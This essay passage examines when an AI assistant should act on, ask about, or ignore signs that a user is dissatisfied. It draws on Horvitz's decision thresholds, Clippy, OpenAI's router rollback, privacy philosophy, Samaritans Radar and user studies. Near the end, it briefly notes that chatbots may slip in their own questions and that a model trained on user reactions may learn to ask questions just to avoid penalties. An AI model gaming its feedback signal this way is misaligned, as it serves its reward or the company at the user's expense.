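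The rule compares what the user can expect to gain from help with what they can expect to lose. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a particular change. If they do want it, making the change leaves them better off by *b* than doing nothing would. If they don't, it leaves them worse off by *c*. The expected gain from acting is then:

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The expected benefit of a change is positive when *p*, the probability that the change is right, is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain from a right change and *c* is the loss from a wrong one. The assistant can therefore act on a weak suspicion when a wrong change would do little harm compared with the good a right one would do, but it has to be nearly certain when the harm would be much greater than the good.

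Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to keep the tenant's future letters short, and that a right change would help her by 3 units while a wrong one would harm her by 2. The assistant should make the change if the chance that it's right is above 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4, so a change can be worth making even when it's somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

Horvitz adds the option of asking. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted change, but it's also worth less than a wanted change that simply happens. Say that asking gains 2 if she does want shorter letters and costs 0.5 if she doesn't. The expected gains are:

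acting: 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

asking: 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 0.5

| Probability that she wants shorter letters | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0** | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | **0.25** | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | **0.75** | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | **2** |

The assistant should leave her alone below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.6, and act above 0.6. The option of asking raises the threshold for acting from 0.4 to 0.6, because between those values acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still.

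The thresholds depend on the situation and on what the assistant would do. Horvitz points out that an unwanted intervention does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which calls for more certainty, while an unmet need does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which calls for less. If the assistant were about to send the landlord a second email, the harm to the tenant from a mistake might be 12 rather than 2, and the assistant would have to be 92% sure before acting was better than asking.

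Designers can also make mistakes less harmful. Horvitz recommends giving people an easy way to dismiss help, and doing less when the user's goal is uncertain. He tried these ideas in LookOut, an assistant that read incoming email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A writing assistant could similarly put a short version of the letter under the long one. If the tenant doesn't want it, she has lost only a second or two, so even a weak suspicion that the long letter doesn't suit her would justify adding the short one.

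The rule requires the probability that the user wants a particular change, but a dissatisfaction detector estimates the probability that she is unhappy. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the tenant disliked the first draft, but thinks the length, the tone and the missing date are equally likely to be the reason. The probability that she wants shorter letters is then only about 27%. Given the numbers above, the assistant should ask her, however sure it is that she disliked the draft.

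LookOut had an easier task because it only had to predict whether a user wanted help with scheduling. It was initially trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and continued to learn from whether people opened their calendars soon after reading a message. An assistant that shortens a letter seldom gets such clear evidence of whether it guessed right. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting, so the people affected by bad guesses could decide how many to tolerate.

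### The Office Assistant

By 1999 Microsoft had already released a much more famous helper, the Office Assistant, which many users couldn't stand. It came with Office 97 and usually appeared as an animated paperclip that people called Clippy. When someone began a letter, it popped up with a message that pointed this out and offered help. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

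The idea had serious research behind it. Microsoft's page on *The Lumiere Project* describes prototypes that used a stream of events in the software to estimate what a user needed, and traces components of the Office Assistant to them. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* page mentions "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software, and later usability tests of the Office Assistant.

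The paperclip was probably right that people were writing letters, since a page that starts with "Dear" is very likely a letter. But most adults can write a letter without help. If one in twenty wanted help, even asking would leave users worse off by an average of 0.375 each time, using the figures above, and people who wrote letters every day would bear that loss every day. Dismissing the offer several times is also good evidence that someone doesn't want it, which should lower the estimate further.

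LookOut behaved very differently. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before they turned to their calendars, and had LookOut wait longer before offering help with longer messages. If the user didn't answer, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. He modeled it on a "courteous butler" who notices when people are too busy even to reply.

The Office Assistant therefore shows that software shouldn't act when the probability is too low, but it doesn't show that software should never act unasked. However, defenders of the rule could say the same after any failure. The rule's results depend on how accurate the estimates of *p*, *b* and *c* are, and designers who are proud of a feature will tend to overestimate how many people want it. Microsoft released the Office Assistant even though it employed one of the leading experts on when to interrupt people.

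### Who acts on these signals now

Some companies use people's reactions to train their models, as Cursor does with its coding assistant. Others have used them to change how a product handles each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models, according to its system card.

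Switching models is a better signal of dissatisfaction than most because it takes some effort, so people seldom do it by accident, and it suggests a remedy. A user who gets a quick answer and then picks the reasoning model probably wanted more thought, but it's harder to tell what a user who leaves wanted. If the router learned that certain kinds of questions tend to lead to a switch, it could send the next one to the slower model without waiting for a complaint.

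The launch still went badly. Developers complained of degraded performance, and many people blamed the router, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then withdrew the router in stages, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 11 December 2025 it stopped switching models automatically for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. In March 2026 it moved the feature into a settings menu for the other plans, and in September it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes. By the end of October, most users chose how long ChatGPT should think, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists an automatic setting for business customers.

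This doesn't prove that the router guessed badly. OpenAI said it removed the feature from the free plan "to maximize choice", and gave no figures on how often the router had chosen well. Reasoning also takes longer and costs more to run, so speed or money may have mattered more than accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster to mean better, and that OpenAI should have educated them instead of removing the feature. If that's right, some users may have been impatient with the answers that served them best. Even so, OpenAI went back to letting people choose, despite having hundreds of millions of users to learn from.

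OpenAI still acts on what it observes across its users. In January 2026 it shortened the default thinking time for one of its models because, it said, "we observed users prefer faster responses". The same update accidentally shortened the Extended setting, so people who had explicitly asked for longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

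Two other features come closer to Horvitz's middle option. Since August 2026, ChatGPT can ask whether the user is still there when a voice conversation running in the background of a phone seems to have gone quiet, and it ends the session only if nobody answers. In September, OpenAI announced that its agent model GPT-6 Astra would come with monitoring for signs that an agent may have misread its instructions. If the monitor finds any, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review the work and decide what to do. Because it looks for the agent's mistakes rather than the user's annoyance, it could catch a failure the user hasn't noticed.

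## The case for taking users at their word

Horvitz's rule accounts for the harm an assistant does by guessing wrong. The case for taking users at their word rests on the worry that an assistant can do harm even when its guess is correct. If the tenant says a letter is fine although it disappoints her, she has chosen not to show her disappointment. On this view, the assistant should go by what she says, even if it could tell how she feels. Most of the philosophers behind the argument were writing about people who watch other people, so it isn't obvious that their reasoning applies to software.

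### Managing impressions

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to the stage in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). People perform for whoever is present, showing their strengths and hiding the preparation. Véliz (2022), in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, gives the example of waiters, who perform among the tables and can relax in the kitchen. The audience usually cooperates by looking away from an embarrassing mistake or changing the subject, since everyone has an interest in keeping up appearances.

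Goffman thought these performances carry a moral claim. *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* (Susser, 2016) quotes him as saying that someone who presents himself as a certain kind of person "automatically exerts a moral demand upon the others" to treat him as one. If that's right, when the tenant says a letter is fine, she is both reporting her mood and asking the assistant to treat her as a satisfied customer.

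The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended leaving things unsaid in "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), an essay prompted by the American press's detailed coverage of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. D'Arcy explains in a review, also titled *Concealment And Exposure*, that Nagel starts from the "sheer chaotic, tropical luxuriance" of people's inner lives. People couldn't deal with one another if all of it were visible, so they hold a lot back and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. Nagel doesn't consider this dishonest, because everyone knows the convention.

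People can avoid acknowledging something they all know. Berstler's *The Structure of Open Secrets* describes a family whose grandmother left a will that unfairly favours her son Chet. Everyone, including Chet, knows that it's unfair and that he would make a scene if anyone said so. When he says the will is fair, his relative Amelia agrees, which fools nobody but keeps the family on speaking terms.

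The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor bases a general right to privacy on this interest in managing impressions. In the opening statement of "What Is the Right to Privacy?" (2015), reproduced in Ethical Psychology (2019), he describes it as an interest in "a reasonable measure of control" over how people present themselves to others. Marmor disagreed with Judith Thomson, who doubted that privacy protects any single interest and saw it as a cluster of other rights, such as those over one's body and property.

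Marmor thinks people need an environment predictable enough that they can tell what their conduct will reveal, though they aren't entitled to complete control over what they reveal. Typically, you have good reason to assume that by doing X you reveal Y to A (Marmor, quoted in barnoldlaw, 2014). On Marmor's view, as described in *The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024), somebody violates your right to privacy when they manipulate this environment without adequate justification and significantly reduce your control over what you reveal.

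The tenant probably assumes that her three-word reply reveals only what it says. If software infers that she's disappointed because the reply is shorter than her earlier messages, she has revealed something she had no reason to expect. A company could partly meet this objection by telling users what it does, since she could then predict what a short reply would reveal. But she would have to pad her messages to hide her mood, which is a strange thing to expect of someone who only wants a letter.

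Susser adds that people need some say in how others interpret what they reveal. He imagines a student who falls asleep in every class. Her instructor could reasonably assume she parties too much, but she works nights and looks after her young son in the mornings. The instructor has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate information, and he would find that out only by asking. Susser objects that information technology removes the occasion to ask. People often don't know that somebody is forming an impression of them, and whoever is forming it has tools to do so without their help.

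### Why accuracy isn't enough

Most objections to software that reads emotions concern its mistakes. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, sets these aside and imagines a system that makes hardly any. It infers a broad range of feelings in real time from signals such as face, voice, behaviour and physiology, and it allows for differences between individuals and cultures. She argues that such a system would still do harm. Her argument has five steps:

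1. People produce many emotional expressions on purpose, and use them to do things as well as to report feelings. An apology begins to repair a relationship, and a clinician's calm voice reassures a patient.
2. These expressions work only if they are partly opaque. Observers have to interpret them, can get them wrong and stay open to correction. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction".
3. An ideal system would hand observers a diagnosis of the feeling underneath, and they would start to judge the expression by whether it matched.
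4. The expression would then fail even when the person stood by it. A clinician couldn't reassure anyone while a screen showed her own fear, and a polite smile over mild irritation could start the quarrel that it would otherwise have prevented.
5. All of this happens because the system is right, so making it more accurate doesn't remove the harm.

Prégent considers the objection that manners would adapt, as they have to other technologies. She replies that some goods can't survive the change. A person can apologize while still irritated, and so take responsibility for an attitude that her feelings don't yet match. She can no longer do that if the other person forgives her only when a detector confirms her remorse. Prégent also accepts that exposing hidden feelings would sometimes protect people from malice, and that this may justify closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings with their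 own rules and accountability. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* reports that she also sees uses for the technology in detecting neurological disorders early and helping people who find emotions hard to recognize.

The third step, a prediction about how people would treat the readings, is the most open to doubt. Prégent supports it with examples rather than experiments. A patient who could see that his doctor was nervous might admire her composure more. The prediction is more convincing for institutions, which have to justify their decisions and would find an official reading hard to ignore. In another of Prégent's examples, from the Leiden article, a hospital system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable before an operation. The surgeon is going through a divorce and worrying about one of her children, and she has to explain this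 to her employer to defend her fitness to operate.

In that example, the system is right about the surgeon's feelings, but the hospital wrongly treats them as a measure of her competence. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it treated the tenant's displeasure as a request for a particular change.

Horvitz's rule can accommodate Prégent's point with one more term. With *p*, *b* and *c* as before (the chance of a right guess, its benefit and the harm of a wrong one), let *d* be the harm of exposing a feeling that the user had kept to herself, which arises only when the guess is right. The expected gain from acting becomes:

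*p*(*b* − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to tell the tenant that she seems unhappy with a letter, and that *b* and *c* are both 2.

| Probability that she is unhappy | No harm from exposure (*d* = 0) | Slight harm (*d* = 0.5) | Serious harm (*d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

When *d* is larger than *b*, the remark does more harm than good even if the detector is never wrong. When *d* is small, the assistant only has to be a little surer before it speaks. Most people would be only slightly embarrassed if a machine noticed that they disliked a letter about a boiler. Someone drafting a message to an estranged parent might mind a great deal, and better detection wouldn't help that person.

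In her dissertation, *Emotional privacy*, Prégent defines the term as the ability to manage how legible one's feelings are to others, and argues that it deserves recognition as a moral right of its own. Her proposals for regulation are more modest. She wants people to keep reasonable control over how others interpret their expressions, by which she means limiting the authority that institutions give to an inference, since consent to data collection offers little protection against a powerful employer. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a rule that an inference about the user's mood never outranks what the user has said.

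### "Thanks, that's fine"

Suppose the landlord hasn't replied after a week, and the tenant asks the assistant for a firmer letter. She reads it and types "thanks, that's fine". A detector rates her as probably dissatisfied, so the assistant tells her she seems unhappy with the letter and offers to rewrite it.

Even if the detector is right and she finds the letter stiff, the reply could still annoy her, because people say "that's fine" to announce a decision as well as to describe a feeling. She may have decided that a stiff letter will do. Prégent argues similarly that an apology's sincerity depends on whether the speaker stands by it, not on what she feels as she speaks. The tenant can be disappointed with the letter and still mean what she said about it. If she does, the assistant has overlooked her decision, and she has to discuss her mood with it before she can send the letter.

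The assistant could have used the same inference differently, or not at all.

| What happens | What the tenant can tell | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system infers that she's unhappy, and nothing in her chat changes | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company discloses it |
| The assistant tells her that she seems unhappy | It has drawn a conclusion about her mood | Deny it, explain herself or leave |
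| The assistant writes the next letter differently without comment | The letter is different | Ask for another version, without knowing why it changed |

The philosophers of self-presentation disagree about which of these is objectionable.

Véliz objects to the inference itself. She imagines spies who bug your home because they suspect your cousin, who lives with you. They never interfere with how you present yourself and don't plan to pass on what they hear, but you have plainly lost privacy, and their discretion afterwards doesn't restore it. She uses this example to argue, against Marmor, that privacy differs from control over self-presentation. In her view, you have privacy with respect to someone to the extent that they know nothing personal about you and can't see, hear or touch you where people usually don't want attention.

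Véliz disagrees on this point with *Evil Online* (2018), by the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeroen van den Hoven. The book describes a woman who runs into her ex-partner and his new lover and is visibly anxious. The others notice and say nothing, which Cocking and van den Hoven regard as respect for her privacy. Véliz regards it as kindness, because the woman lost her privacy about her feelings as soon as everyone noticed them. If Véliz is right, an assistant that infers the tenant's displeasure and tactfully says nothing has been kind to her but hasn't protected her privacy.

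Nagel's argument applies mainly to telling her. Philosophers distinguish what two people each know from what they know together. Berstler defines joint knowledge as an endless series in which both know something, both know that both know it, and so on. The New Yorker's *Do You Know What I Know?*, which discusses the psychologist Steven Pinker's work on the subject, illustrates the difference with the emperor's new clothes. Two people can each see that he's naked without being sure that the other knows. Once someone says it aloud, they can't go on as if they hadn't noticed. The assistant's remark has much the same effect on the tenant, who could have left her disappointment out of the conversation but now has to deal with it there.

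These thinkers disagree most about whether the assistant should change the next letter without comment. Cocking and van den Hoven argue that when someone is trying to look calm but biting his nails, his friends can promote his privacy and autonomy by soothing him without mentioning his anxiety. An assistant that quietly made the next letter less stiff would be doing something similar, and would spare the tenant an awkward exchange. Susser's argument counts against this, because the assistant would be acting on an impression the tenant had no part in forming. The nail-biter can also often tell that his friends are soothing him, and can laugh and say he's only cold, whereas the tenant sees only a different letter.

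### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans, which runs a telephone helpline for people struggling to cope, tried to act on distress that people hadn't addressed to anyone in particular. On 29 October it launched Samaritans Radar, a free application that searched tweets for phrases associated with distress, such as "I hate myself". When the application found one, it emailed a subscriber who followed the tweet's author, with a link to the tweet and guidance on offering support. In its launch statement, Samaritans (2014) called the application "an online safety net" that would give people a second chance to see a call for help.

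The application scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* reports the charity's defence that subscribers could have seen these tweets anyway. This was true, but a person with few followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, and Radar changed that. On Marmor's account, people might object even though their tweets were public, because they had relied on a predictable environment and the charity altered it without telling them.

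Some people in the charity sector praised Samaritans for trying something new, but many Twitter users with mental health problems were alarmed. They said they would have to censor themselves, and that a stalker or bully could subscribe and learn when they were most vulnerable. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that the app had made some of them feel more vulnerable. At the launch, a Samaritans director had warned that ignoring the issue risked driving discussion of distress underground, and critics feared Radar would have that same effect.

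The charity first let organizations exclude their tweets from the scans, and after the complaints it extended this to individuals. But to opt out, people had to know that Radar existed and write to the charity. On 7 November, nine days after the launch, Samaritans suspended the application. It apologized a week later, closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* reported that the charity had by then concluded that Radar was "not the right online tool".

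Part of the trouble was that Radar's designers, as Responsible Data notes, mistook negative tweets for cries for help when many people were only expressing how they felt. A better algorithm could have reduced those mistakes, but it would have increased the danger from stalkers, who gain more from accurate alerts. Radar is therefore a real example of Prégent's claim that accuracy alone doesn't justify using such a system.

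The Radar case is weaker evidence about assistants, however. Radar told other people about someone's distress, whereas an assistant that comments on a letter tells only the user. Radar also ran for only nine days, too short a time to learn whether its alerts helped anyone, and the charity withdrew it because of objections rather than measured harm. But some of the people it monitored may have been in danger, which is a much stronger reason to intervene than a stiff letter, and the charity still concluded that it had intervened in the wrong way.

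### Whether the argument applies to an assistant

A sceptic could say that all this wrongly assumes the assistant is an audience. People don't hide their irritation from a thermostat. If the tenant doesn't care what the assistant thinks of her, she isn't keeping up appearances for it, so it can't spoil them.

One reply is that the audience needn't be real. Barry Schlenker's definition of impression management, quoted by Susser, covers "real or imagined" people, and an assistant that writes like a person could well serve as an imagined one. The evidence for this is mixed. Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers, but Heyselaar's larger experiment didn't reproduce that result.

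A better reply is that real people may see what the assistant infers. Susser also quotes the psychologist William James, who thought a person has in practice as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion matters to her. The tenant may not care what a program calculates about her, but if she wrote to her landlord from a work account, she might care very much whether her manager could read that she had been irritable on Tuesday. Who should have access to such inferences is a separate question, but the argument from self-presentation is stronger when a company stores them where people can see them than when they disappear with the chat.

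An assistant should respect a user's stated decision whether or not she cares what it thinks of her. When a shopper tells a self-checkout machine that she doesn't want a receipt, the machine shouldn't print one, even though she isn't worried about what the machine thinks of her. The assistant should respect the tenant's "that's fine" in the same way.

Another doubt is that people who hide displeasure out of politeness often don't want it to stay hidden. A diner who says the soup is fine just to avoid a fuss may still be glad if the kitchen uses less salt tomorrow. Users also often stay silent with assistants without trying to hide anything, and a user who couldn't be bothered to complain might be pleased if the assistant noticed the dissatisfaction anyway.

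Menges rejects the rule that others may learn something personal about you as long as this doesn't conflict with your deeper wishes. He argues that your colleagues would infringe your right to privacy if they learned about your hard childhood by listening at the keyhole while you told your partner, even if you wouldn't mind them knowing. By the same reasoning, the tenant may not mind if a company knows that she disliked a letter, but that doesn't give the company permission to work it out.

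The analogy is imperfect because the tenant was writing to the assistant, with no closed door between them. An assistant that registers her curtness is more like a colleague who notices her tone of voice in conversation. For minor complaints about a letter, the objection from politeness therefore seems to count considerably against the idea that inference alone wrongs her. It does much less to excuse telling her that she seems unhappy, just as a diner who would welcome better soup tomorrow still doesn't want the waiter to tell him he is obviously lying about today's.

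Menges also directly criticizes theories that define privacy as control, including Marmor's. Suppose you email friends abroad to tell them you've fallen in love, but your housemate, to make your life difficult, has hacked the email provider so that nobody can decipher the message. The housemate has manipulated your environment and reduced your control over how you present yourself, so on Marmor's account he has violated your right to privacy. But nobody has learned anything about you, so Menges concludes that the housemate has interfered with your freedom and autonomy, not your privacy.

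This criticism of Marmor's definition seems to succeed, at least for anyone who shares the intuition. Similarly, if the tenant clicks the assistant's thumbs-down button after the company has disconnected it, she has lost control over what she tells the company, yet it would be odd to say that the company has invaded her privacy. But the case for taking users at their word depends only on the claim that people have a serious interest in deciding what to show, not on Marmor's definition. Menges's example supports that claim, because the housemate does wrong even though he learns nothing.

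Menges's own theory is also compatible with the argument. He holds that others should make personal information about you flow only if the flow expresses, and doesn't conflict with, your "deep self", meaning the stable desires you have for their own sake. This protects the tenant from some inferences without giving her a veto over everything that affects how she appears. It also implies that building a detector wrongs nobody until someone uses it. Menges says the same of a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls and never switches it on. But a company would find the theory hard to apply, because it would need to know a user's stable desires before it could tell whether it was allowed to infer her passing wishes.

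The hardest case for this view is an assistant that says nothing and does better next time. The tenant said only that this letter was fine, so an assistant that makes the next one less stiff hasn't contradicted her. Rewriting the letter she had already accepted would overrule her, and she would have every right to be furious if the assistant sent the rewritten version to the landlord.

The quiet improvement could still be a mistake, because the assistant, like Susser's instructor, may have the facts right but misinterpret them. Perhaps the letter disappointed her because it was too mild, and the assistant will now make the next one milder still. She can't correct a conclusion she doesn't know about. The risk grows if the assistant keeps applying its conclusion for months, or if it also changes how it treats her, for example by becoming more apologetic or leaving out unwelcome news.

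The assistant can make many improvements without judging her mood, though. If the letter has the wrong date for the boiler's failure, the assistant can find the mistake by comparing the letter with what she told it. It can then point it out without suggesting that she wasn't being honest when she said the letter was fine.

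## The case for asking the user

An assistant that suspects a problem can ask about it. When the tenant requests the email again in other words, it could reply, "Should I shorten it, or just add the date?" On this middle view, the assistant may ask a question based on an inference but may not act on the inference alone. The tenant doesn't have to complain first, and the assistant follows her answer even if the detector disagrees. If she ignores the question, the assistant changes nothing.

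Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue for similar restraint in *Position*, saying that what an agent can legitimately claim to understand should limit when and how strongly it intervenes. They borrow a model from research on employees, who have some fixed duties with little room to improvise and, around those, a zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes are easy to correct. Anything beyond that zone is overreach. Writing the tenant a second draft would fall within the zone, but emailing her landlord again would be overreach.

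Kaur and colleagues also point out that an agent can be confident only about possibilities it has considered. An assistant choosing between length and tone may become very sure that the problem is length, when the tenant has actually realized that the letter should go to the letting agent. The assistant can find this out by asking, if its question allows for an answer it didn't expect.

### What each way of asking costs

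| Form | Example | Cost to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Should the letter set a deadline?" | She has to read it, think and reply before she gets her letter |
| Offer of alternatives | A short draft under the long one | She has to compare two drafts, but needn't write anything |
| Satisfaction survey | "How useful was this letter, from 1 to 5?" | A few seconds, usually with no benefit to this letter |
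| Lasting control | A setting for short letters | She has to find it, and remember it when she needs a long letter |

Clarifying questions vary a lot in how much trouble they cause. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge an agent one unit for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

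An AI judge rates each question's readability *r* from 0 to 20 and its value *v* from 0 to 10. A question has a high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. Suppose two questions to the tenant both score 18 for readability. Asking when the boiler failed, which she has already said, might have a value of 0 and so count as 2.1 units of effort. Asking whether she wants to set a deadline might have a value of 9 and count as only 1.2. The measure seems to track real effort. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the measure on which was more work 75% of the time, excluding ties.

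The researchers then limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. Without a limit, the models had asked 2.84 on average. The limits reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of their score on the tasks. Models that asked more often didn't gain more from asking. Having a model check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13%. Most of the benefit seems to come from a few good questions. But an AI model played the users and supplied its preferences when asked, so the experiment can't show how many real people would have replied.

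### Feeling understood

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and its reply followed their answers. Everyone saw one correct reply and two that broke a requirement.

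| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also accepted more mistakes. Some of this was reasonable, because their replies suited them better. But that doesn't explain why they accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and only 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. If the assistant asks the tenant how the landlord should contact her and then gets her phone number wrong, she may be less likely to notice because it asked, so a mistake she would have complained about could become a silent failure.

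However, these questions came before the reply. A question prompted by signs of dissatisfaction comes afterward, when the user may already have found something wrong. Being asked then could make her check the next draft more carefully.

### Offers nobody asked for

Asking permission may not make unrequested help more welcome. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 571 American workers imagine preparing a presentation with an AI tool. In one version, the workers asked the tool for help. In another, the tool offered to work on some ideas and added, "Would you like me to proceed?" In a third, it said it had taken "the liberty of helping" and attached a draft.

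The researchers measured how much the help made people doubt their competence. The average score was 2.47 when people had asked for help, 2.93 when the tool offered it and waited for a yes, and 2.84 when the tool went ahead without asking. The difference between the last two scores isn't significant. The effects were small, and people may react differently to a real tool than to an imagined one. The tenant also asked for her letter, so a question about it is less presumptuous than an unprompted offer. Offering to help her express herself more clearly would be more presumptuous.

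Timing also affects whether people engage. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 15 professional developers worked for five days with an assistant that made unprompted suggestions. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after they saved a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after they declined an edit. This complicates the middle view, because a declined edit is one of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction, and so a likely time for the assistant to ask. The assistant may do better to wait until the tenant starts her next letter. It could then say, "You asked for a shorter version last time. Shall I keep this one short?"

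A concrete offer may also work better than a general one. In a user study of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that offers unprompted help in daily life, the 20 participants preferred specific, usable information to being asked whether they needed help. This suggests that adding a short draft below the long one would work better than asking the tenant, "Can I improve this?"

### What platforms learned from surveys

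Social media companies have far more experience of asking users than the makers of assistants do. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with specialists from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. A platform can survey users about only a small fraction of post views, so it trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said.

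One platform reported that predictions of users' survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation. For most users, a ranking based on surveys still relies on inference from other people's answers.

Guesses based on users' answers can still be more accurate than guesses based on behaviour alone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules predicted a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised that to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Training on a survey can be expected to improve the results of that same survey, but there is still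 good reason to run one, because without it Meta wouldn't have known that about half of the matches its rules predicted were wrong.

Polite or undemanding answers are a problem for surveys too. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave satisfied viewers several grades to choose from. An assistant could similarly ask the tenant which of two drafts she prefers, since she can choose one without criticizing either.

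Platforms also learned that using signals other than engagement can lower use at first and raise it later. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that judged clarifying questions by their effect over two weeks could likewise miss a later benefit.

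The company also chooses what to ask, and it may not choose for the user's sake. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions at Meta. Asking people how likely they were to come back for similar posts improved predictions of whether they would return the next day, from 78% correct to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to ask the first question, even though the other two are more about the viewer's own benefit.

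*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) gives customer-service chatbots a piece of information to obtain. When the moment seems right, the bot answers the customer, adds a linking sentence and then slips in its own question. A model trained on users' reactions may also learn to ask questions to avoid penalties. An assistant's question is therefore considerate only if the answer can improve what the user gets.

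### Whether the buttons work

Lasting controls such as "not interested" let users object once instead of every time. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Defaults have much more influence than preferences do. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. So the fact that the tenant never changed a setting is weak evidence that she likes long letters.

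A few people's clicks can help everyone else. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dislike, partly using clicks on the X in the corner of posts. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

The person who clicks may benefit less. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). Volunteers installed a browser tool with a button for rejecting a video. In a randomized experiment, the researchers checked how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos, using research assistants and a machine-learning model to judge similarity. Mozilla gives these results:

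| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the best control let more than half of the unwanted videos through. The control whose name most clearly describes the user's complaint did worst. One participant said the algorithm seemed "incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". European investigators later found much the same with TikTok's button.

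The test is four years old, and YouTube may have improved its controls since. Resemblance is also an imperfect guide to what people want, since someone who rejects one video about boilers may welcome another. But the results show how asking can fail even when people answer. If the tenant sets her letters to "short" and keeps getting four paragraphs, she has wasted her effort and will probably ignore the next question too. With an assistant, at least, she can see at once whether it followed her instruction.

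### Asking about values

Asking about every post or letter would be exhausting, so a system could ask what matters to the user in general and apply the answer widely. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. When asked what they wanted in an ideal feed, they all gave unreliable news at most one of ten coins, yet all of them had engaged with it in a one-minute scrolling task.

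Each participant chose an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and said which values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked 15 posts by those values, discarding any they thought unsuitable. Most talked about balance and accuracy, and fewer about entertainment. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a ranking by engagement did, and had about as much political variety. These feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

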